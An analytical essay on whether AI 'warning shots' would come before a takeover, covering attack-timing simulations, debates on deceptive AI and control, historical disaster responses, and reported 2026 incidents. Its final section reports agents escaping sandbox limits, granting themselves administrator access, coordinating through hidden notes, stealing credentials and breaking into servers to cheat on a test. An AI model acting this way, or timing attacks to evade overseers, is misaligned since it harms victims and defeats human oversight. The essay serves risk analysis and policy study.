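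Fast enough progress can reverse this result. In another version, systems appeared over 50 years, during which the preparation they needed fell from 100 years to one and the standard deviation of their guesses fell from ten years to a tenth of a year. A system released at the start would not attack until about year 70, even if its guess was three standard deviations too low. A system released at the end would be ready by about year 51 and would estimate this accurately, so the first attack was well prepared. When titotal lowered the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, a system with an equally bad guess would attack in year 40, so the first attack was premature again.

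An early attack could still succeed. The simulation doesn't specify how the chance of winning grows with preparation. If it grew by eight percentage points a year, reaching 80% after ten years, an attack after three and a half years would succeed 28% of the time. Some failed attacks might also be too weak for anyone to notice.

A cautious AI could allow for its own errors and wait until it was almost certain to win. titotal replies that not every AI would be so patient and that waiting is also risky for the AI, since people might shut it down or a rival might act first. A weak system that expected its makers to replace it might gamble on a tiny chance of success.

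### When the AIs make the same mistake

The simulation draws each guess independently, and a thousand independent guesses will almost always include one that is far too low. Real AI systems could share many of their errors, because they may have learned from much the same text and may all lack some information they need, such as how governments would react to an attack.

Suppose that each guess combines the right answer, an error that all the AIs share and an error of each AI's own. The lowest of a thousand independent draws falls on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The first attack therefore comes on average after

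10 − 3.24σ years,

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual error. The shared error moves every attack earlier or later by the same amount, but it averages out over many runs. In the table below, the two errors together always have a standard deviation of two years, as in the original simulation.

| Hostile AIs | Individual error (σ) | Average date of first attack | Chance that the first attack is not early |
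|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 years | 3.5 years | almost zero |
| 10 | 2 years | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 6.8 years | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 years | 8.4 years | 20% |
| 1,000 | none | 10 years | 50% |

If σ is 0.5, a thousand AIs give about as early a warning as three independent ones. The first attacker is also more likely to win. If, as before, the chance of winning grows by eight percentage points a year up to 80%, the first attacker wins about 65% of the time instead of 28%.

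People would also have less time to use the warning. With independent errors, the average AI attacks about six and a half years after the first one. With σ at 0.5, the gap is 1.6 years. But catching one of a thousand near-copies would reveal a lot about the other 999, which might not be true if the systems were very different.

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Hubinger expects AI systems to be very alike, especially in whether they share their makers' aims. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so most organizations will use copies of an existing one. Rivals that train their own will tend to imitate what has already worked, because a failed attempt is so expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to build new ones, and the new ones may inherit the same flaws.

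Hubinger concludes that a warning about deceptive AI is unlikely. If the first advanced system deceives its makers and they don't notice, the other systems will probably share its aims, and they could all wait for the best moment to act together. An AI that expects its successor to share its aims also has one less reason to act early, because it loses little if people replace it.

A commenter on Hubinger's post agreed that AI systems would share algorithms but expected developers to adapt them to different tasks with different data, which could give them different aims. The commenter also pointed out that humans are very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems might conflict if each aimed to get something for itself. Hubinger replied that adapting a general system to a task would probably not change its underlying aims, though he was unsure how coherent those aims would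 be.

titotal expects the opposite, "thousands of wildly different AI's trained in wildly different conditions". An alliance of AIs would then have to trust its most foolish members not to give it away. If the alliance tried to eliminate them, people might detect that instead.

Systems with very different aims might misjudge human defenses in the same way, which would delay the first attack even if they never cooperated. But copies of one system might judge their chances of success differently if people gave them different information and resources. The simulation is good evidence that many independent attackers would produce an early failed attack, but it cannot show that attackers would be independent.

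### Stronger systems may give fewer warnings

Titotal acknowledges that the argument fails if progress is very rapid, because an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable before any weaker one had time to fail. Gan's full-speed takeoff is less extreme, but a warning halfway up its capability scale would leave only three months to respond. Carlsmith worries that if highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious warnings, researchers and governments will have little time to take in the evidence. He would therefore prefer warnings to come early, when the systems are also easier to control.

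Slow progress would leave more time for smaller failures to happen first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on warning shots predicts that a loss of control would develop gradually and then suddenly, and describes a framework for tracking the signs. But gradual change can be easy to ignore, and Carlsmith thinks relying on warnings is "overoptimistic" even if progress is slow.

One of his reasons is that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect. Bad behavior could therefore become rarer as systems become more capable, even if their aims have not improved. Developers might conclude that they had solved the problem, or that a lack of intelligence had been its only cause.

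The period of visible failures might be very short or never happen. Carlsmith notes that an AI needs to understand the world fairly well to see why power would be useful, and much the same understanding would let it see what it would lose by getting caught. A commenter on Hubinger's post similarly argued that if AI systems become good at deceiving people and at judging whether a takeover would succeed before they become able to take over the world, the first real attempt could succeed even though all three skills improved gradually.

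Besides a failed takeover, smaller deceptions could serve as warnings. Another commenter replied that people constantly deceive others for smaller gains and often get caught. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money long before any AI could take over the world. The first commenter accepted that small deceptions were plausible, but expected them to make companies and governments only moderately more careful. An AI that needed to keep people's trust for its plans to work would also have a reason to avoid small crimes.

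*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. More misbehavior could therefore go unseen, though this doesn't show that the systems are misbehaving more often.

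### Signs that people can explain away

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that warnings have already come and that most people have dismissed them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that early signs of danger will nearly always look minor. For example, an AI might try to escape only rarely, and only in an artificial test. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, which is far beyond any human's intelligence, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Each attempt would be only slightly better than the ones people had already heard about, so it would not seem new. By the time an attempt was serious enough to alarm everyone, it might also succeed.

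They also argue that any disaster people survive will probably have come from a fairly weak AI. They believe a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first move that gave people a chance to shut it down, so a disaster people survived would not directly demonstrate the danger that worries them most. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the real problem was bad people and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorists had tricked the AI into helping, companies could say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

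titotal makes almost the opposite prediction about the public. A company might insist that its AI killed people because of a glitch and not because it had rebelled, but titotal doubts that journalists or voters would care about the difference. The post concedes that a laughably bad first attack could make people complacent. It argues that this would matter mainly if there were few hostile AIs, because a series of attacks, each stronger than the last, would be hard to dismiss.

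That reply is strongest when errors are independent, because the attacks are then spread over many years and begin with the least competent AIs. This gives people several chances to learn. If a thousand AIs attack within about three years, the series of attacks is much shorter and begins with a better-prepared one.

A warning might work without alarming the public. One commenter on Hubinger's post thought that politicians would act if experts agreed and could explain the danger simply, and that laboratory evidence might be enough to produce that agreement. A participant in the forum discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggested that it would be convincing to catch a model clearly trying to copy its own weights out of its developers' control. Some attempts would look harmless, and the best evidence would be a series of actions to defeat security measures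 that made sense only if the model was trying to escape. The participant did not claim that people were likely to catch a model doing this, and noted that such a model might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way.

Even experts who agree that something went wrong may not know how to fix it. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which respond to bad behavior by retraining the system until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Carlsmith notes that penalizing an AI for lying might teach it not to lie, or might teach it to tell only lies that its trainers can't detect. In the second case, the AI would still be dangerous, but its trainers would no longer see the warning.

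Carlsmith also expects some developers to continue after a clear warning, for profit or because they think the risk is small. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about the problem in the 1980s. He acknowledges that harm from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace to its source.

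### Accidents and misuse

All the scenarios so far involve an AI that works against people, but a disaster could also come from people misusing AI or from an AI making a mistake. These disasters don't require an AI to reveal hidden aims, so they could still happen even if AIs became better at hiding those aims.

titotal applies the simulation to human plotters as well. If one group knows that its AI-controlled weapons need ten years of testing and another believes exaggerated claims that they will be ready in one, the second group attacks first and probably fails. Few people want to rule the world, so this effect might be weak. Many more would like to rob a bank vault or seize control of a large company or a small country. Those goals are also much easier, so AI that can help achieve them should arrive earlier.

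Attacks on power grids, pipelines and other essential services are a likely source of such warnings. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, it is "essentially assured" that the next attack of this kind will involve help from AI. The harm could be very visible. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing systems led the company to stop pumping fuel, causing shortages across the southeastern United States even though the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. A similar attack with AI probably would not change many minds, according to the post, because experts and films have predicted such attacks for years and people may get used to them one at a time.

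A pandemic would be harder to ignore, but people might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. Researchers still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and they don't know where the 1918 flu began. The post adds that a company whose AI had helped design a virus might not have kept the conversation, or might prefer to hide it. The culprit might also have used a freely downloadable model, which no company monitors.

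An AI that completely shares its makers' values could still cause a disaster by accident. For example, titotal imagines a military drone that mistakes paintball players for soldiers, and a delivery system that sends a smallpox sample to the wrong laboratory. Even a simple program could kill billions if somebody connected it to nuclear weapons. The damage an AI can do by accident depends on what people let it control as well as on how intelligent it is, so serious accidents could happen well before any AI was capable of a takeover.

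Accidents and misuse make a warning much more likely, but they also make it weaker evidence of the danger that Carlsmith describes. In Ana's example, a warning raised the probability that AI was dangerous from 40% to 80%. Suppose that accidents and misuse add a separate 70% chance of a disaster, whether AI is dangerous or mild. The chance of at least one warning then rises from 60% to 88% if AI is dangerous and from 10% to 73% if it is mild. Someone who learned only that an AI disaster had happened should raise the estimate from 40% to just 45%. To learn more, they would need to know whether the AI had followed a criminal's instructions, made a mistake or pursued an aim of its own.

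## Have past disasters led to lasting precautions?

A timely warning lowers the risk only if people respond to it and keep responding. AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of a reactor meltdown or a pandemic, so the best evidence on how people respond comes from other fields, and it is mixed. After accidents, nuclear engineers made changes that seem to have lasted for decades. Americans buy more flood insurance after a flood, but the increase disappears within ten years.

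### When a disaster changes policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book about how governments choose what to work on. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop mostly independently, and a new policy becomes possible when they come together. A disaster can make a problem prominent, but there still has to be a solution that politicians want.

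In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether anyone will act on them or how much effect they will have.

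Many disasters attract attention but change nothing. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reviews later research and concludes that sudden, severe or widespread events have more influence. Suddenness helps partly because officials who can call an event unforeseeable are less exposed to blame. How people describe an event also matters, because it narrows the solutions they consider. Existing agencies and laws matter too. A single event is often not enough. Research on floods suggests that communities tend to act once they have accumulated experience of a problem.

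The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after years of deadlock over oil spills. The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed airport security around the world. School shootings in the United States also dominate the news, but they seldom lead to new policy because both sides use the attention to promote their own view of the problem.

A government can pass a new law after a disaster without having learned anything from it. DeLeo and colleagues note that many such laws only give more money to existing programs, without any review of whether those programs work. Researchers have to look at what happened afterward to find out whether a response reduced the danger.

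### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear power has a long enough accident record to help answer this question. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) compared accidents across the industry by their cost in 2013 dollars, concentrating on those that cost at least $20 million because smaller ones often go unreported. The yearly number of these accidents per operating reactor fell from the 1970s onward and dropped significantly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It then stayed at about 0.003, or just over one a year across the world's reactors.

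The 2015 draft of the paper tests whether the trend changed after Chernobyl. Two separate curves, one for the years before the accident and one for the years after, fit the data for 1970 to 2014 better than a single declining curve, even with a penalty for the extra parameters. Within the later period, any further decline is too small to distinguish from chance. One would expect this pattern if the accident prompted a burst of reform with lasting effects. But the rate had been falling for well over a decade before Chernobyl, and other changes in the late 1980s could have contributed.

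Engineers can name what they changed after particular accidents. The draft takes several examples from Jukka Laaksonen, a nuclear industry executive. After a reactor fire at Windscale in England in 1957, designers adopted the principle of putting several barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. After Three Mile Island in 1979, plants got full-scale simulators of their own control rooms, new emergency instructions and risk studies specific to each plant. In response to the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which a tsunami struck a Japanese plant, designers are moving toward reactors that can cool themselves for long periods without outside electricity.

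According to the draft, the median cost of an accident above the $20 million threshold also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the drop was a reaction to Three Mile Island and reflects both better safety and fuller reporting of small accidents. The drop is weaker evidence of better safety if much of it came from fuller reporting.

The most expensive accidents did not become cheaper. After 1980, the chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is roughly

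(20/x)^0.55.

By this formula, about 12% of accidents cost more than $1 billion and 0.9% cost more than $100 billion. An accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare, so a few enormous accidents account for most of the damage. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. That estimate excludes any improvements made in response to Fukushima, because these were too recent to measure.

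In a shorter article, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) go further and suggest that past reforms "apparently spawned" the extreme accidents. The evidence for this is thin. American reforms did not govern Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor. The early record is also short, with only 44 accidents above the threshold before 1980. Even if the formula for later accidents had applied then, there would have been a 73% chance that none of the 44 cost as much as Fukushima's $166 billion. The absence of such an accident before 1980 therefore doesn't show that the risk was lower.

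A more cautious reading is that the industry became good at preventing the kinds of accidents it had already had. An AI company could do the same by fixing each failure its users notice. It would then have fewer accidents and fewer warnings, while the chance of the worst outcome stayed the same.

### Safer plants or fewer plants?

Accidents also become rarer if an industry stops growing. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that nuclear development slowed dramatically around the world after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If this slowdown were the only reason accidents became rarer, countries would have prevented them by giving up some nuclear power rather than by making it safer.

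But Wheatley and colleagues count accidents per operating reactor, so a smaller industry would not by itself lower their rate. The number of reactors also kept rising sharply until about 1990, more than a decade after Three Mile Island, and then leveled off. The drop in accidents per reactor after 1986 must therefore have come mostly from changes in the reactors, in how people ran them or in what they reported.

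American estimates support this. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*. By the early 2000s, the estimate was one case per 20,000 to 50,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers usually calculate such figures by listing the ways a plant could fail and giving each a probability. Wheatley and colleagues think this method underestimates failures that set off other failures. After Fukushima, one assessment raised the estimated near-term risk by as much as the previous 30 years of improvements had lowered it.

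The slowdown in construction did limit the total number of accidents. If the world had twice as many reactors with the same accident rate, it would have more than two large accidents a year instead of just over one. Wheatley and colleagues similarly warn that a burst of construction could cancel the gains in safety. The two explanations may also overlap, because when an industry builds few new plants, a larger share of its reactors have operators who know them well.

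Fewer reactors do not necessarily mean less harm overall. Wheatley and colleagues did not count the risks of doing without nuclear power, such as air pollution from the coal that replaces it. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that people can learn from a disaster and keep the lesson for decades, but weaker evidence that they will find the best balance between improving a technology and using less of it.

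### Flood insurance and forgetting

The response to a flood fades much faster. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) studied how many Americans buy flood insurance before and after a large flood in their community. Ordinary home insurance doesn't cover floods, so homeowners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a federal program. The program doesn't raise a home's premium after a flood, and Gallagher assumes that the chance of another flood stays the same, so a jump in sales suggests that people have changed their minds about the danger.

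The main data cover every flood from 1990 to 2007 for which the president declared a disaster. Gallagher compared each community with itself in the year before the flood, and allowed for statewide changes in each year. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood. The increase peaked at 9% a year later, then shrank steadily until, after nine years, he could no longer detect it.

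These are relative increases, so a town with 100 policies would have 109 at the peak. Even that increase is small, given estimates cited by Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance.

People do not seem to have been responding to new information. Most communities already had decades of flood records and detailed maps, so one more flood added little information about the long-run risk. Insurance sales rose by about the same amount after less costly floods as after more costly ones. If the same town flooded again, sales rose and fell in the same pattern. In unflooded towns that shared a television market with a flooded one, sales rose about a third as much, whether or not the two towns had similar flood histories.

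Gallagher considers two main reasons for the decline. Residents may forget the flood, or those who remember it may move away and newcomers may not know about it. The data do not clearly show which is responsible. Sales returned to normal faster in growing communities, which fits the second explanation, but counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from counties with few. Either process could affect AI companies and government agencies, which also lose people who remember past failures.

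If the increase shrinks evenly over nine or ten years, an extra policy lasts about five years on average. In the original four-state example, a response that faded this fast would lower the eventual chance of extinction only from 40% to 38%, instead of to 30%. But homeowners have to pay every year to stay insured, while a law usually remains in force until someone repeals it, and a control-room simulator is still there after everyone who remembers the accident has retired.

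The contrast suggests that a precaution lasts longer if people have to make an effort to end it. Gallagher similarly suggests selling flood insurance for several years at a time or renewing it automatically. After an AI disaster, a voluntary promise by companies or a budget that needs yearly approval would be more like ordinary flood insurance, while a permanent licensing rule would be more like the nuclear reforms. A government could still gradually relax its enforcement of that rule.

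### Covid-19 and the case for pessimism

Nate Soares thinks governments have already failed to handle a problem much easier than AI. In early 2021, he advised people worried about AI to practice by working on pandemic policy. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argues that a smaller AI disaster would not lead the world to restrain AI, because a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars did not lead it to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs deadlier or more contagious to study them.

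Soares's comparison is meant to make pandemics the easier case for precautions. Governments often pay for the laboratories, so they could simply stop, and he thinks only a handful of researchers have much interest in continuing. AI has huge commercial forces behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet Soares wrote that by October 2022, advocates of pandemic precautions had achieved "approximately nothing". The United States was still funding research that he considers dangerous and spending little on measures that might help.

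Soares discusses the reply that AI may need only modest help from governments, which he finds hard to understand. Another reply is that the advocates were too young and too little known in 2021, and that officials will listen to them once they are more senior. He has some sympathy for this second reply, but doubts that sensible advisers make much difference.

Readers of the post raised stronger objections. One pointed out that Covid-19 is a single case and that governments have acted firmly on other threats, sometimes before any disaster. They fixed computers ahead of the year 2000 and secured Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and they track asteroids that might hit the Earth. Another reader, defending Soares, answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has. On this view, Covid-19 matters because it showed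 that advocates could not achieve even an ordinary success.

The strength of this defense depends on how much imperfect precautions reduce the danger from AI. They help little if only a nearly perfect policy can prevent extinction. But if each improvement removes some of the risk, as in the four-state model, a mediocre response to a warning could still prevent extinction in many of the worlds that receive one.

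Readers also questioned how hard anyone had tried. Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a plan by President Biden. One reader who knew about the episode blamed a lack of public pressure, saying supporters had enough influence to get the money into the plan but not enough to keep it there. Another noted that Congress seemed to have approved smaller sums. A reader who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic came away thinking that governments were easy to influence and too few people were trying.

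A year and a half may also have been too soon to judge. One reader experienced in institutional reform said campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law, citing an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare the right to negotiate drug prices. Later events partly support this objection. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes President Trump as preparing to crack down on risky virus research, years after Soares declared the effort a failure. But a response this slow would be of little use if AI advanced quickly.

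The Covid-19 pandemic was also an unusual disaster. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it built up slowly, lasted a long time, affected the whole world and did not surprise experts. They counted references to several diseases in *The New York Times* and the records of Congress between 1995 and 2020. Covid-19 profoundly affected what politicians and journalists discussed, but by early 2021 it had led to little learning that would help with similar dangers.

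An AI disaster could be easier to act on than Covid-19 was. If a system shut down a power grid in one afternoon, people would know the date and the place, and investigators might have records of what the system did. Nobody has proved that a laboratory caused Covid-19, so there was no agreed cause to justify banning dangerous experiments. Scientists had also been arguing about those experiments for years, and Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that the debate became more public and more bitter after the pandemic began. The failure to ban them is therefore fairly weak evidence about how people would respond to a disaster with an obvious cause.

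Soares is still right that AI has stronger commercial interests behind it, and a dispersed AI disaster could be as hard to interpret as the pandemic. One reader suggested that the leading AI companies might instead respond to a warning by slowing down without any new law. This could be faster than legislation, though competition would make it hard for one company to act alone.

### What makes a response more likely

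These cases suggest that people are more likely to act when the cause of a disaster is clear, as it was in the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The closest equivalent for AI might be a model caught trying to escape, which would show both impressive abilities and clearly bad aims, according to the participant in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*.

A sudden disaster is also more likely to prompt precautions than slow harm, because everyone hears about it at once. But officials would find it harder to call an AI disaster unforeseeable, since prominent researchers have spent years predicting one. Officials might be slow to admit that the predictions were right.

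Attention doesn't last long, so it helps to have a proposal ready. Kingdon's theory implies this, and the oil spill illustrates it, since Congress had been arguing over the issue long before the tanker ran aground. A proposal also needs organized supporters. The $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was in a major bill but was dropped when supporters could not defend it against other priorities.

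Finally, there must be time to act. The nuclear industry had decades to improve its plants. Even the Oil Pollution Act became law almost 17 months after the spill, nearly as long as the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model of AI development. Congress can move faster. About ten weeks after September 11, it passed a law putting the federal government in charge of airport screening. A response to a late AI disaster would have to be at least that quick.

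None of these studies measures all five conditions together, so nobody knows how much each one matters or whether a disaster could lead to lasting precautions without some of them. The examples are also a biased sample, because people remember Three Mile Island and the *Exxon Valdez* partly for how much changed afterward and forget many disasters that changed nothing.

The bias could be large. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 disasters lead to serious reform, and that people later remember 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80. Of the 23 disasters they remember, about 65% led to reform. Someone judging from memory would think serious reform more than three times as likely as it is.

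Gallagher avoids this problem by including every declared flood, however obscure, and the response he finds is small and temporary. The nuclear database is broader than a list of famous accidents, but it still has gaps. French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety. Wheatley and colleagues note that almost none of these appear on the international scale of nuclear accidents. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because when precautions succeed, there is no disaster to remember. For example, few people think of preparations for the year 2000 computer bug as a government success, because so little went wrong.

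### When a pandemic leaves no time for AI

A LessWrong post from the summer of 2026, the source of the earlier examples about pandemics and pipelines, proposes criteria for judging possible AI warning shots. Three of them also appear in research on focusing events: suddenness, a clear cause and a ready response. The criteria also include whether the event would be vivid, surprising, early enough to act on and likely to turn people against AI. The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

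People might want more AI to help with a disaster that AI had caused, whereas nobody wanted more oil tankers to clean up after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The spill is therefore not a close parallel when judging whether people would turn against AI, which is a harder case than most of the technologies in the historical record.

The post treats a pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI as obviously vivid, sudden and unexpected. DeLeo and colleagues would probably dispute "sudden" and "unexpected", since they argue that pandemics build up over weeks or months and that experts see them coming. The doubts raised in the post are mostly about whether anyone could show that AI was involved and whether governments would have attention to spare.

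A severe pandemic could overwhelm governments without slowing AI much. Covid-19 did not stop AI development, and OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, during its first months.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much the delay could raise the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a pandemic struck at the start of a full-speed takeoff with a single developer. If the government immediately imposed a twelve-month pause and the developer moved its computing power into safety research, the total risk would be 15%. If the pandemic delayed the same pause by twelve months, the risk would be about 31%. It would be about 51% with a 15-month delay and 75% with no pause at all.

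This objection applies to severe pandemics during a period of rapid progress. If dangerous AI were still ten years away, governments could deal with the outbreak first and AI afterward, although public interest might have faded by then. A very severe pandemic might also slow AI by interrupting chip production or data center construction. Governments did take drastic measures during Covid-19, closing schools and borders within weeks, but they aimed them at the virus. A government would have to recognize AI as part of the same emergency before it used such powers to restrain it.

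## How have companies and governments responded to AI incidents?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into the computer systems of another company and of the Australian government. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. Nobody was hurt, and the agents seem to have been trying to finish tasks OpenAI had given them. The incidents count as warning shots because they could make people act on a larger danger.

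### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, copied four private stores of source code and took login credentials and some internal data, according to the technical report OpenAI later published. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the site's public models and data.

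The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got around that restriction, guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would have made no difference. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* said that what happens inside leading AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

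Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI-based monitoring, and announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI began investigating a separate alert in its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on July 21.

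OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In May, its agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software library, and an internal team noticed some of the notes and some forbidden internet use. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the library, and OpenAI found that they had given themselves administrator access. It rebuilt the library, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

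OpenAI could have acted on each of these near misses before anyone outside the company was harmed. It responded to the crash by fixing the particular flaws, but let the tests continue. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were cooperating through their notes.

The response after July 20 was much stronger. OpenAI stopped the hacking test, shut down the prototype and its derivatives, and cut its research systems off from most of the internet, accepting that this would slow its research. It also expanded its use of software that scans agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble and alerts staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and improved its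 own alerts.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. But staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test go on, so the rule about pausing when in doubt may matter more than the additional monitoring. Other parts of the plan were unfinished when OpenAI published it, including a tool for halting tests across the company and a protocol for deciding who can order a pause.

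### What the attack was a warning about

OpenAI apparently accepts that the Hugging Face incident was a warning shot, judging by the headline of Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026). People can still interpret the incident in different ways. OpenAI's first announcement described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which makes the attack sound like an extreme case of cheating on an exam. But the agents also collected credentials and administrator rights because these helped them reach that goal. Carlsmith worries that more capable systems might likewise seek power as a means to almost any aim.

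Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, so investigators could establish much of what the agents did. They cannot tell from these records whether a future system with larger aims would behave the same way. Gwern's doubts about warning shots therefore apply even to an incident with unusually good evidence.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that defenders need more access to AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, safeguards blocked its requests because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a freely downloadable model instead, and it advises other organizations to have one ready. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program for cybersecurity defenders and encouraged others to apply. The advice may be sound, but it shows how an AI incident can increase demand for AI.

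### The Medicare breach

The other break-in happened earlier, on June 18, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages released to Australia's parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

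OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent got past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems might also have been affected.

OpenAI discovered the breach of a Medicare portal in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test runs because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Both incidents were warning shots, and without the Hugging Face attack, Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach.

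OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. On September 10 it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then made it public in a speech at the United Nations, about 14 weeks after it happened.

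The Hugging Face attack became public within days because the victim noticed it. In the Medicare case, the public depended on OpenAI to search its records and tell someone. A 14-week delay would be longer than the last three months of Gan's full-speed takeoff, which are the most dangerous.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and on November 10 it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) shows, although a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), presented it as settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting rule and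 sets no start date.

The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is considering a new criminal offense for failing to prevent such incidents. It has not released the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

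### Promises, bills and changed practice

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Publishing these cases lets the public learn more about such incidents than it could before. The company had been under heavy pressure since July, when Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives across the industry wanted its account of the Hugging Face attack.

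OpenAI's list is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on how hard the company has looked and what it chooses to publish. Agents may have behaved worse in May and June than later, or OpenAI may have searched those months more closely. A company that searched less would have a shorter list and might look safer. Mandatory reporting would help with incidents companies already know about, but the rules would also have to require companies to search for others.

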